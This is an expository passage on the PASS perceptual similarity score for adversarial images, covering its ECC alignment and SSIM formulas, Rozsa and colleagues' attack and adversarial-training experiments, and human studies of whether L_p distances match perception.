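The algorithm chooses the homography that maximises the enhanced correlation coefficient (ECC). It treats each picture as a vector, subtracts the vector's mean from every entry and divides by the length of the result. Let a be the vector obtained in this way from the original x, and b the one obtained from the transformed picture ψ(x̃, x), where x̃ is the changed picture. Rozsa and colleagues write the problem as minimising ‖a − b‖. Because a and b both have length 1,

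‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2a·b,

so the smallest distance gives the largest a·b, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two pictures. Subtracting the mean cancels a uniform change in brightness, and dividing by the length cancels a uniform change in contrast. A copy that is merely brighter than the original already has a correlation of 1 and needs no realignment. MathWorks' *ECC image alignment algorithm (image registration)*, which describes one implementation, says that the search follows gradients and can locate a shift to within a fraction of a pixel.

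Evangelidis and Psarakis, in *Projective Image Alignment by Using ECC Maximization*, recommend homographies because they have exactly the number of parameters needed to account for all possible camera motions, which is true for a flat scene or a camera that rotates in place. But a face has depth, so when someone turns their head, the nose moves further across the picture than the ears, and part of one cheek disappears. No homography can undo this, so the alignment step handles the paper's own example only approximately.

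Homographies also include changes that people would notice, and the PASS formula has no penalty for large transformations. A homography can stretch an image, so an ideal alignment would restore a face whose aspect ratio had been reversed, and PASS would be close to 1. Yet Rozsa and colleagues give this distortion as an example of what an operator would notice. An ideal alignment would also turn an upside-down 6 back into a 6, even though people read it as a 9. In practice, a gradient-based search may fail to find a transformation so far from its starting point, and the score then stays low because the alignment failed.

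Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, convert both pictures to greyscale, which they say SSIM requires, and align them with OpenCV, an image-processing library. The alignment search stops after 100 iterations, or earlier if an iteration improves the correlation by less than 0.01. Because of the greyscale conversion, PASS can miss changes in colour. With the usual weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, raising every red value by 59 and lowering every green value by 30 leaves the grey picture almost unchanged. PASS is then about 1, although the picture is noticeably redder and the L_∞ size is 59/255.

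### Comparing brightness, contrast and structure

Wang and colleagues designed SSIM to judge image quality, which they distinguish from the visibility of a change. Multiplying all the brightness values in a photograph by the same factor can change it obviously without bothering viewers. They argue that the light reaching a viewer depends on both the illumination and the surfaces it falls on, and that people mostly look for the structure of the objects, which does not depend on the illumination. SSIM therefore compares brightness, contrast and structure separately, which makes it better suited to judging whether a perturbed image is plausible than whether the perturbation is invisible.

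The comparison uses small windows. For a window in the original x and the same window in the changed picture y, let μ_x and μ_y be the mean pixel values, σ_x and σ_y the standard deviations, and σ_xy the covariance, which is large when pixels that are brighter than average in one window are also brighter than average in the other. (Rozsa and colleagues call σ_x the variance, but the formulas need the standard deviation.) The brightness, contrast and structure terms are

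L = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)

C = (2σ_xσ_y + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)

S = (σ_xy + C₃) / (σ_xσ_y + C₃).

The small constants keep the fractions stable when a window is nearly black or nearly uniform. For 8-bit pixels, Wang and colleagues use C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5, C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5 and C₃ = C₂/2. They call these values somewhat arbitrary but found that their experimental results hardly depended on them. Each term can have its own exponent, so that one can count for more than another. Rozsa and colleagues follow Wang and colleagues in setting all the exponents to 1, which makes the window's score L × C × S.

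Each window is 11 pixels square. Pixels near the centre count most, with weights that follow a Gaussian curve of standard deviation 1.5 pixels. The centre pixel carries about 7% of the total weight, and a pixel five steps to the side carries less than a two-hundredth of the centre's share. The window moves across the picture one pixel at a time, and SSIM is the average of all the window scores. PASS is the SSIM of the aligned pair:

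PASS(x̃, x) = SSIM(ψ(x̃, x), x).

Wang and colleagues assumed that the two signals were already aligned. The alignment step in PASS makes that assumption more realistic for shifted or rotated pictures.

### A worked window

Suppose the pixels in a window have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows four changes, each with a root-mean-square size of 10, so all four have the same L_2 size. For simplicity, the noise has a mean of exactly 0 and is uncorrelated with the picture. For the shift, neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.875, as in a fairly smooth texture, and the shifted window has the same mean and contrast as the original.

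| Change | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM | SSIM after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to every pixel | 0.995 | 1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Increase contrast by half | 1 | 0.926 | 1 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Add noise of standard deviation 10 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Shift by one pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 1 |

Adding 10 to every pixel raises the mean from 100 to 110 but doesn't change the pattern. The brightness term is (2 × 100 × 110 + 6.5)/(100² + 110² + 6.5) ≈ 0.995, and the other two terms are 1. Noise raises the variance from 400 to 500 but leaves the mean at 100 and the covariance with the original at 400. This mostly lowers the structure term, which becomes (400 + 29.3)/(20 × 22.4 + 29.3) ≈ 0.90.

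Without alignment, the shift gets the lowest score of the four, slightly below the noise, although it only moves the texture by one pixel. The score is even lower for finer detail. Vertical stripes two pixels wide, alternately 80 and 120, also have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, but a one-pixel shift changes half the pixels by 40. The covariance falls to about 0 and SSIM to about 0.07. Aligning the pictures brings the score back to 1, except along the border, where some of the original has moved out of the frame. If the shift is a fraction of a pixel, the algorithm has to estimate values between pixels, which slightly blurs fine detail and keeps the score a little below 1.

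The formulas are easier to interpret when rearranged. The brightness term equals

1 − (μ_x − μ_y)² / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁),

and, because C₃ is half of C₂, the contrast and structure terms multiply to

1 − (variance of the change) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂).

Like L_2, SSIM starts from squared changes, but it divides them by measures of the window's brightness and variation. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 lowers the score to 0.40 in a nearly uniform window with a standard deviation of 2, but only to 0.98 in a highly varied one with a standard deviation of 50. Adding 10 to every pixel barely changes the score when the mean is 100, but lowers it to 0.06 in a completely black window. Wang and colleagues relate this to two known properties of vision. People notice changes in brightness roughly in proportion to the existing brightness, and a strong pattern makes a weak one on top of it harder to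 see.

Whole pictures at the same L_2 distance from an original can have very different SSIM scores. Wang and colleagues added noise with a root-mean-square size of 50 to part of the boat photograph, which gave an SSIM of 0.30. They then adjusted the noisy picture to raise or lower SSIM as far as they could without changing its L_2 distance from the original. The scores they reached ranged from −0.54, for a picture with the contrast reversed in places, to 0.93, for one that preserved the local structures very well. SSIM can be negative because the covariance is negative where light and dark have changed places.

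SSIM has separate terms for brightness, contrast and structure, so a user can tell which of them caused a low score. In *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025) accept that SSIM is interpretable but say it misses key properties of perception.

### An adversarial image under PASS

Rozsa and colleagues define an adversarial image as the solution of a constrained problem:

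minimise d(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) ≠ y and PASS(x̃, x) ≥ τ.

Here d is a measure of dissimilarity and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. An adversarial image is the one with the smallest d from the original among all misclassified images whose PASS with the original is at least τ. If every misclassified image has a PASS below τ, there is no adversarial image. The minimum-norm problem would still have a solution in that case, however visible the perturbation.

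Under this definition, an adversarial image must have a minimal perturbation. Rozsa and colleagues use a separate term, "hard positives", for images that meet a PASS threshold but need not be the closest misclassified ones, and they recommend training on these images.

The definition leaves d open, with 1 − PASS and an L_p norm as suggested options. If d is 1 − PASS, a shifted or rotated copy has a dissimilarity of nearly 0, provided the alignment succeeds. Any such copy that fools the classifier is therefore close to the best possible solution, and a copy shifted twice as far may be just as good. Minimizing d then no longer means finding the smallest change in any ordinary sense. Small geometric changes do sometimes cause errors. Rozsa and colleagues tested networks on a million digits with slight random distortions and noise, and about 2.2% of the digits fooled the networks.

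If d is an L_p norm, shifted copies count as distant again. The search then favours small changes to pixel values, and PASS only rejects solutions that look too different. This is closer to what Rozsa and colleagues do. They choose a pattern of pixel changes, scale it up until the label changes, and measure the result. These changes usually don't move the objects in the image, so the alignment step has little to correct and PASS should be close to ordinary SSIM.

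### Choosing the threshold

Rozsa and colleagues say that τ may vary with the dataset and the network, but gives a quantitative threshold within any fixed domain. Their 2016 paper does not derive a value. For training on ImageNet, they kept only altered pictures with a PASS above 0.99. *Facial Attributes* (Rozsa, Günther and colleagues, 2018) uses 0.95 for photographs of faces. It takes this figure from *Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm* (Flynn, Ward and colleagues, 2013), a pilot study of when people notice JPEG compression in greyscale pictures. Because that study measured only whether people notice a change, its threshold does not show which visible changes are plausible.

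In the worked window, raising the minimum score from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the largest allowed standard deviation of the noise from 6.7 to 2.9. The content of the picture affects this limit as much as the score does. At 0.95, the limit is 1.9 for the nearly uniform window and 16 for the busy one. MNIST digits have large areas of uniform black and photographs usually have more texture, so the same value of τ permits quite different perturbations on the two datasets.

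Image size also affects the score. Changing one pixel affects every window that contains it, up to 121 windows, which is 15% of the windows in a 28 × 28 digit but about 0.24% of those in a 224 × 224 photograph. The same local change therefore lowers the average much more for the digit. In the photograph, a threshold of 0.95 would allow 5% of the windows to score 0 if all the others scored 1. Those windows could form a block about 50 pixels square, which anyone would notice.

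The network's input size can affect τ, because researchers crop or rescale the pictures to fit it. There seems to be no other reason for τ to depend on the network, since whether a person notices a change, or finds it plausible, depends on the picture and the viewer. If researchers lowered τ for a network that was hard to fool, changes that are easier to notice would count as adversarial, and the network would look less robust than others tested at a stricter threshold.

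### The word "psychometric"

The 2016 paper calls PASS a "psychometric" measure, and Yuan and colleagues' survey includes the word in the measure's full name. "Psychometric" normally describes measurements of people's abilities or judgments, but PASS is calculated entirely from pixels. Rozsa and colleagues say that it is more consistent with human perception than L_p norms, but they report no experiment in which people compared altered pictures. The existing evidence was for SSIM, which Wang and colleagues had checked against people's ratings of compressed photographs. Adversarial perturbations are a different kind of change, and a later behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that SSIM did not fit human perception of small image changes either.

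## What the PASS experiments found

In 2016, Rozsa and colleagues used PASS to compare three attacks and to select altered pictures for training. The networks are old and the training test was weaker than today's tests, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show in some detail how the score behaves.

### Choosing a direction

Each attack chooses a direction for the perturbation, then searches for the smallest step in that direction that changes the label. The search takes longer and longer steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval. Every image it produces has whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. A smaller perturbation in a different direction might still change the label.

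The first attack is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount. The second, fast gradient value, uses the raw gradient, so a pixel with twice the gradient changes by twice as much.

These two attacks produce only one picture each per input, while the third, hot/cold, can produce one for every wrong label. It uses the network's scores before they become probabilities. The attacker chooses a wrong label as "hot" and treats the original label as "cold", then makes a list with one number per label. The hot label gets the absolute value of its score, the cold label gets minus its score, and the others get 0. Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in training, converts this list into a direction in which to change the pixels.

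Suppose a handwritten 9 has a score of 12 for "9" and 7 for "4". If "4" is hot, the direction is 7 times the gradient of the "4" score minus 12 times the gradient of the "9" score. Moving in that direction usually raises the "4" score and lowers the "9" score. The hot gradient is weighted by the absolute value of the hot label's score because that score can be negative, and a negative weight would push it down instead of up.

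### Lower L_∞ size, lower PASS

The paper prints four altered versions of a 9 from MNIST, all of which fooled LeNet, a small digit classifier.

| Attack | New label | PASS | L_∞ size (out of 255) | L_2 figure as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 4 | 0.727 | 13 | 0.990 |
| Gradient value | 4 | 0.979 | 22 | 0.196 |
| Hot/cold, most similar class | 4 | 0.977 | 22 | 0.198 |
| Hot/cold, second most similar class | 2 | 0.965 | 24 | 0.239 |

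The gradient sign image has the smallest L_∞ size but by far the lowest PASS. The same pattern appeared in a larger set of digits altered to fool three LeNets. Taking the sign seems to cause the low PASS scores, because hot/cold images also scored much lower when the attack used only the signs of its direction.

Rozsa and colleagues conclude that neither L_2 nor L_∞ corresponds well to PASS. Their printed digits support this only for L_∞. L_2 puts the four images in exactly the same order as PASS, with the gradient sign image furthest from the original. (The caption calls the L_2 figures "per pixel", but changes of at most 13 to 784 pixels could not give more than 0.46 on that reading, so only their order and ratios are informative.)

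This reversal is expected from the formulas, because SSIM, like L_2, starts from squared changes, and the raw gradient is the efficient direction for L_2. The black background of a digit widens the gap, because the gradient sign perturbation covers almost the whole picture while the raw gradient concentrates on fewer pixels. Suppose the sign attack raises half the pixels in a black window to 13 and leaves the rest at 0, because they cannot get any darker. The brightness term is then about 0.13, the other two terms multiply to about 0.58, and the window scores only 0.08. A viewer may or may not judge faint grey specks on black so harshly.

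All four digits fall within the usual L_∞ budget for MNIST, which is 0.3 (about 76 out of 255). A PASS threshold of 0.95 would exclude only the gradient sign image.

### The goldfish

The ImageNet example is a photograph of a goldfish, altered to fool GoogLeNet and the much deeper ResNet-152. The last column of the table converts the printed L_2 figures into total lengths on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The "per pixel" description does fit here, since the figures for the gradient sign images equal the total length divided by the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph.

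| Network | Attack | New label | PASS | L_∞ size (out of 255) | L_2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Gradient sign | starfish | 0.341 | 21 | 31.9 |
| GoogLeNet | Gradient value | loggerhead turtle | 0.663 | 120 | 17.5 |
| GoogLeNet | Hot/cold, most similar class | mud turtle | 0.986 | 25 | 2.4 |
| GoogLeNet | Hot/cold, 13th most similar class | box turtle | 0.975 | 25 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | Gradient sign | cock | 0.917 | 4 | 6.1 |
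| ResNet-152 | Gradient value | blowfish | 0.983 | 17 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Hot/cold, most similar class | bee | 0.992 | 14 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-152 | Hot/cold, 13th most similar class | cock | 0.997 | 7 | 0.8 |

GoogLeNet misclassified all four of its goldfish images, but Rozsa and colleagues counted the first two as failed attacks because their PASS was too low. This is the clearest case of PASS working as intended, by keeping a visibly damaged picture from counting as adversarial just because the network misclassified it. The two failed attacks don't show that GoogLeNet is robust on this photograph, since the hot/cold method found misclassified versions much closer to the original.

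The paper gives no threshold for these decisions. The researchers accepted the gradient sign image for ResNet-152, which scored 0.917, although the later threshold of 0.95 would exclude it. The threshold of 0.99 that they used for their own ImageNet training would also exclude both GoogLeNet images they accepted.

The customary ImageNet L_2 budget of 3.0 allows the same four goldfish images as any PASS threshold between 0.975 and 0.983. The L_∞ budget of 4/255 allows only one image, the ResNet-152 gradient sign image, which has the lowest PASS of that network's four images. The example is therefore good evidence that PASS and L_∞ disagree, but it gives no reason to prefer PASS to L_2.

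### Training past the boundary

The researchers made "hard positives" for training by enlarging adversarial perturbations, for example by 5%, to push the images past the decision boundary. They argued that training on images exactly at the boundary moves it only slightly, while training on images further out corrects more of the region where the network is wrong.

To test this, they trained three LeNets on the 60,000 standard MNIST digits and used each one to generate altered digits. They then retrained each network three times on altered digits, which gave nine networks for each type of added image. They tested the networks on the 10,000 standard test digits and on 70,000 altered digits kept out of training.

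| Images added in training | Error on standard digits | Error on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| None (base network) | 0.937% | 64.21% |
| Gradient sign | 0.790% | 31.06% |
| Gradient value | 0.697% | 29.61% |
| One million randomly distorted digits | 0.697% | 48.35% |
| Hot/cold, all nine wrong labels | 0.683% | 21.10% |
| The same, with perturbations enlarged by 5% | 0.673% | 14.85% |

On the standard digits, these rates amount to about 94 mistakes for the base network, 79 after gradient sign training and 67 for the best method. The paper gives a spread of ±0.122 percentage points for the gradient sign result, slightly more than the gap between it and the best result. The base networks were trained for 10,000 iterations, compared with 30,000 in total for the others, and the table includes no network trained for the extra iterations on ordinary digits. Some of the improvement over the base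 network may therefore come from longer training.

The differences on altered digits are much larger, but the test favours networks trained on hot/cold images. Of the 14 types of altered digits, each with 5,000 images, 12 were versions of hot/cold and only one was made with gradient sign. The hot/cold training sets were also bigger, with about 340,000 images compared with 37,663 for gradient value, so the test does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Going from five hot labels to nine reduced the error on altered digits only from 21.52% to 21.10%.

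The last two rows give a fairer comparison because both use hot/cold with all nine wrong labels. Enlarging the perturbations by 5% cut the error on altered digits from 21.10% to 14.85% and changed the error on standard digits by about one mistake in 10,000. This supports the case for hard positives, although the test set also included hot/cold images enlarged by 5% and 10%.

These figures cannot be compared with robust accuracy. Rozsa and colleagues made the altered digits to fool the base networks, then tested the retrained networks on the same kind of digits. They did not attack each retrained network afresh, as an attacker with access to it would. The 14.85% is the share of old perturbations that still worked, and new ones might have succeeded far more often. The paper's table also lists the 17.9% that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for their own adversarial training, but that result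 comes from a different test set.

A further experiment grouped the training images by PASS score. Networks trained on the highest-scoring images did worse on standard digits and much worse on altered ones. Images with intermediate scores gave better results than those at either extreme, and training only on images scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 worked well against altered digits of every score. So the best adversarial examples, as measured by PASS, were poor training material, presumably because they differ so little from digits the network was already trained on.

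On ImageNet, however, the researchers kept only images with a PASS above 0.99. They took 15 correctly classified photographs from each of the 1,000 categories and applied hot/cold to each photograph with 20 different hot labels, which gave 300,000 images. About 250,000 met the threshold, and the researchers added these to roughly 1.28 million ordinary photographs and retrained GoogLeNet. The retrained network's error rate was 30.552%, or 10.604% if a correct label among its first five answers counts as a success.

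The paper claims a gain of 0.000207 percentage points in the first figure for each added image and calls the evidence compelling. Over 250,000 images, that would be a gain of about 52 points, which would mean GoogLeNet had started with an error rate above 80%. The per-image figure must be wrong, so the paper's claim that hard positives help more per image than extra crops of photographs has little support. The paper reports no test of the retrained GoogLeNet on altered images.

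### Later uses by the same group

Most published uses of PASS come from its inventors. In *Facial Attributes*, Rozsa and colleagues attacked networks that detect 40 facial attributes, such as a beard or lipstick, and counted an attack as successful only if PASS was at least 0.95. They compared an iterative gradient sign attack with their own "fast flipping attribute" attack, which uses raw gradients to move the winning score toward zero. The table shows the share of correct answers that each attack could flip in networks trained with the usual loss.

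| Minimum PASS | Gradient sign | Fast flipping attribute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.90 | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| 0.95 | 67.5% | 78.4% |
| 0.99 | 21.9% | 64.8% |

The gradient sign attack does better with no PASS threshold but worse at thresholds of 0.90 and above. PASS therefore has the same problem as an L_p budget, because which attack looks stronger can depend on the threshold.

They also searched for small changes that would correct a wrong answer. On another set of networks, a simpler version of their attack corrected 72.6% of the wrong answers at a PASS of at least 0.95, but flipped only 36.6% of the right ones. They call the misclassified photographs "natural adversarial" images.

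*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) extended hot/cold to deeper layers of a network. Many face recognition systems store a template for each person, which is the average of the network's internal activations on several photographs of that person. They accept a new photograph if its activations are close enough to the template. The LOTS attack changes a photograph of one person, step by step, until its activations are close to someone else's template.

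Rozsa and colleagues used photographs of 12 people to try to impersonate each of some 2,600 others. Fewer than 2% of the attempts failed on an ordinary classification network, and none failed on the template systems. PASS was also slightly higher for the template systems. For Denzel Washington's photograph, it averaged 0.984 on the classification network and 0.990 on the system that compares activations by angle. They conclude that template systems allow less perceptible perturbations. The difference in PASS is statistically significant, but with so many targets per photograph even a tiny difference would be, and nobody checked whether people can see the difference.

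The third use was a test of OpenMax, a replacement for a network's final layer that can label an input "unknown". Rozsa and colleagues compared it with the ordinary final layer, softmax, by attacking both with a version of LOTS. When the attack aimed for high scores for the wrong label, it failed fairly often against OpenMax. For a photograph of a marmot, its success rate fell from 100% with softmax to 64.5% with OpenMax. When the attack instead imitated the average activations that OpenMax uses to represent each label, the rate rose to 99.5%.

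PASS contributed little to this result. The average PASS for successful marmot images was 0.998 with softmax and 0.996 with OpenMax. In their statistical tests, the researchers gave every failed attack a PASS of 0, which lowers the OpenMax average to about 0.64. The tests therefore mostly measure how often the attack failed, although they appear to compare how visible the changes are. Reporting the success rate separately, as their table does, is clearer.

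The scores also depended on the original picture. Altered versions of pure random noise scored 0.999 on average, while altered versions of one regular pattern scored about 0.95. The high score for noise is expected from the SSIM formulas because noise varies strongly.

### Little use elsewhere

Other researchers have mostly mentioned PASS without computing it. Yuan and colleagues describe the score in their survey and consider hot/cold images comparable to gradient sign images but more diverse. In *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) cite PASS as a response to the weaknesses of L_p norms but use L_p norms themselves. They argue that a new measure would not remove the inconsistencies they found between studies, which came from comparing attacks at different single points and with different settings.

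Researchers who wanted a perceptual measure tended to use SSIM directly. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) discusses PASS as earlier work but builds its own attack on SSIM, and *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses SSIM to generate and judge images. *From text to multimodal* (2023), a survey of attacks on question-answering systems, lists PASS among the available measures.

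No paper since the start of 2024 appears to compute PASS. It once had a role in face authentication, but even there, *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication* (2024) measures image quality with SSIM and LPIPS, which is a distance between a neural network's internal activations on two images. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) adds a pixel-error measure and a colour-difference formula to those two. One likely reason is that PASS's alignment step adds work but hardly changes the score for most attacks.

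### Objections to PASS as a measure

The 2016 paper includes no human ratings, so its main comparison is circular. It faults L_2 and L_∞ for matching poorly with "perceptual similarity as defined by PASS", but a disagreement between two measures does not show which is closer to what people see. The best defence is that SSIM already had support from tests on people, and that the extreme cases hardly need an experiment, since anyone can see that the printed goldfish with a PASS of 0.341 is damaged. This does not cover small differences, such as that between 0.984 and 0.990, on which the LOTS conclusion about perceptibility depends. Those would need behavioural tests like the ones Sharif and colleagues later ran on L_p norms.

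PASS is also not a distance in the mathematical sense, even after conversion to 1 − PASS. A copy that realigns perfectly with the original is at distance 0 from it, even though the two pictures differ. PASS can also violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. For example, a texture with a mean of 100 in every window is at distance 0.0045 from a copy brightened to a mean of 110, which is at distance 0.0038 from a copy brightened to 120. These two steps total 0.0083, but the direct distance from the original to the brighter copy is 0.0164, about twice as long.

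The score can also depend on the order of the two pictures, because the order determines which one is resized to match the other. Suppose the changed picture is a half-size copy of a finely detailed original. Enlarging the copy leaves it blurred, so the score is low, but shrinking the original removes the detail that the copy has already lost, so the score is high. The 2016 paper puts the changed picture first when it defines PASS and second when it defines an adversarial image, and doesn't comment on the difference.

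These properties matter little for defining an adversarial image. The definition needs only a threshold, and it always compares a changed image with its own original, so the order of the two images can stay fixed. L_0 is not a norm either, and researchers still use it. However, results that rely on the geometry of norms, such as the distance formula for linear classifiers and the smoothing certificates, do not carry over to PASS.

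SSIM's failure to detect some colour changes is easier to fix. A user can compute SSIM separately for red, green and blue and average the results, instead of converting the pictures to greyscale. For the reddened picture described earlier, with a mean of 100 in each colour, the three scores are about 0.90, 0.94 and 1, and their average is 0.947, just below the 0.95 threshold.

The alignment step still has two weaknesses. It can fail, and it can make a 6 turned into a 9 score as similar to the original. Because alignment maximises correlation, not SSIM, it could even lower the score in some cases. A simple remedy for failed alignments is to compute SSIM with and without alignment and keep the higher value. Limiting the transformation, for example to rotations of a few degrees, addresses the second weakness. The right limit depends on the task, since turning a photograph of a coin upside down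 does not change what it shows.

The published experiments can't show how serious either problem is, because none of the attacks scored with PASS moves or rotates anything. The 2016 paper reports no PASS scores for its randomly distorted digits, which were the natural test of alignment, the one step that distinguishes PASS from SSIM.

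## Whether the distances match what people see

Sharif and colleagues compared L_p norms with people's judgments, asking whether a small distance is necessary and sufficient for two pictures to look alike. It is necessary if every pair that looks alike falls within the perturbation budget, and sufficient if every pair within the budget looks alike.

If people would give a picture the same label even when it is far from the original, attackers who stay within the distance budget miss some usable attacks, and defenders who train only within it leave the classifier open to them. The budget may also include pictures that people would label differently from the original, in which case training on them with the original label teaches the classifier answers that people would reject.

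### Pictures that look alike at a large distance

Sharif and colleagues answer the first question with two CIFAR-10 pictures that earlier researchers had shifted and rotated. A classifier took the altered dog for a cat and the altered horse for a truck. Each altered picture plainly resembles its original, although no participants rated these two pairs. Yet the altered pictures are far from the originals by every norm. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values differ. The L_2 distance is at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, about 32 times the usual budget, and the L_∞ distance is at least 0.87 out of 1, about 28 times the usual budget.

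Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, tested much larger changes on people. One of their attacks recolours a photograph but keeps its lightness, and the other adds texture from a second photograph. They showed 598 online workers an original and an altered version together for three seconds and asked which was realistic. Workers who could not tell would pick the altered version half the time. The workers picked recoloured photographs 43% to 48% of the time, depending on the attack's settings, and retextured ones 41% to 43%. They picked images altered by two conventional attacks with small perturbations about 50% of the time.

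The workers judged which photograph looked real, not whether the two looked alike. A red car and a blue car could both look real and still be obviously different. The study therefore supports the claim that a small norm is unnecessary for plausibility, the standard Rozsa and colleagues wanted. PASS should accept most of the recoloured photographs, because it converts images to greyscale, which discards nearly everything the attack changes.

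### Pictures that look different at a small distance

For the second question, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one each for L_0, L_2 and L_∞, with 399 participants in total. Each participant labeled 25 pictures, choosing each label from a list of ten. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool only a classifier, and a third saw pictures altered to fool people as well. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. If two groups give different labels to their versions of a picture, those versions cannot look alike.

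The L_0 study used the hand-edited digits described earlier. For the other two studies, the researchers used an algorithm that changes SSIM while keeping the L_p size within the limit. They raised SSIM to make the pictures meant to fool only the classifier and lowered it to make those meant to fool people too. The table shows how often participants chose the original picture's correct label.

| Study | Size of the change | Unaltered | Meant to fool only the classifier | Meant to fool people too |
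|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_0, 75 digits | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L_2, 100 CIFAR-10 pictures | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L_∞, 100 CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digit result is the clearest. The participants' majority vote was wrong on all 75 hand-edited digits. Participants were also nearly as confident about these digits as about the unaltered ones, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale compared with up to 4.47 in the other groups, so they plainly saw a different digit. In the L_2 study, confidence fell from 4.31 to 2.97, so many of those pictures were probably just hard to make out.

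The L_2 and L_∞ studies used large changes. The L_2 limit of 6 was 12 times the customary CIFAR-10 budget, and the L_∞ limit of 0.1 was more than three times the customary one. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted L_2 limit in earlier work and chose 6 by trial. They took 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied it to preprocessed pictures on a different scale. At 0.1, even the pictures meant to fool only the classifier were harder to recognise than the originals.

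Two changes of the same L_2 size can therefore affect people very differently, but the study does not show that the usual limit of 0.5 allows pictures that people misread. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might be sufficient, but warn that attacks might then find no adversarial examples. The L_0 result applies more directly to practice, because the hand edits changed slightly fewer pixels than an ordinary attack did.

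CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and participants mislabelled 7% to 9% of the unaltered ones. People might still label a more detailed photograph correctly after the same change per pixel.

### Increasing a change until someone notices it

People can notice changes to a picture that don't stop them from naming it correctly, so naming is a coarse test of whether a distance matches what they see. In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues showed 300 people digits from an attack that changes few pixels, choosing the most distorted examples available. Participants named 94.2% of the altered digits correctly, and a larger L_1 distance did not make them significantly less accurate. But when they rated how similar an altered digit was to its original on a scale from 0 to 10, the rating fell by about 0.02 for each unit of L_1 distance,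 or nearly two points over the range tested.

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues measured the just noticeable difference directly. They had surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used L_p norms. About half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception.

The experiment used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. The researchers prepared ten directions of change for each photograph. A participant saw the original, pressed a key to add the change one step at a time, and submitted the picture once it looked different. Another key let the participant undo steps, as far back as the original.

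Each of eight directions changes a chosen set of colour values. Every step moves each value in the set by 1 out of 255, up if it started below 128 and down otherwise. The sets contain 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 values. Some form a central rectangle, some are scattered dots, and one is a patch around the animal's eyes. Some include only red values, and others include all three colours. The other two directions came from the gradient sign method and PGD.

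Sixty-eight online workers took part. Four extra trials checked their attention with a picture that suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept only the 42 workers who stopped between steps 18 and 22 on all four.

### Ruling out every p at once

If people noticed changes according to some L_p norm, all the just noticeable versions of a photograph would have the same L_p size. Checking every value of p separately would be impossible, but the design makes it unnecessary. After a steps along a direction that selects s values, the perturbation has size

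(s · a^p)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p).

If two directions select equally many values, s^(1/p) is the same for both, whatever p is, so their sizes are equal only if the number of steps is equal. If any L_p distance matched what people see, people would therefore stop at the same step in both directions. This includes L_∞, where the size is a.

For the cat, two directions each changed 288 red values. The median participant stopped at step 62 when the values were scattered across the picture, and at step 37 when they lay around the eyes. If the two directions were equally visible, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 100,000 experiments. L_0 needs a separate argument, because the number of changed values stays the same from step to step. If L_0 determined visibility, a change would be visible from the first step or never, but participants noticed changes only after a certain number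 of steps, even though the number of changed values varied widely between directions.

Two more results from the panda picture contradicted the distances. Participants noticed changes to 288 values sooner when these were all three colour values of 96 pixels than when they were the red values of 288 pixels. They also noticed a change sooner when it covered a central square than when it covered the whole picture, although for any finite p the larger area should be easier to notice. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square stood out on a black-and-white animal.

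The next table gives the sizes of the panda changes at the median stopping step, calculated with the formula above on the 0–255 scale. It includes L_3, which is not a commonly used norm.

| Change to the panda | Median step (also the L_∞ size) | L_1 | L_2 | L_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 31 | 8,928 | 526 | 205 |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 57.5 | 16,560 | 976 | 380 |
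| Central square, 101 × 101 pixels | 6 | 183,618 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Whole picture | 9.5 | 2,547,929 | 4,920 | 613 |
| Largest divided by smallest | 9.6 | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 |

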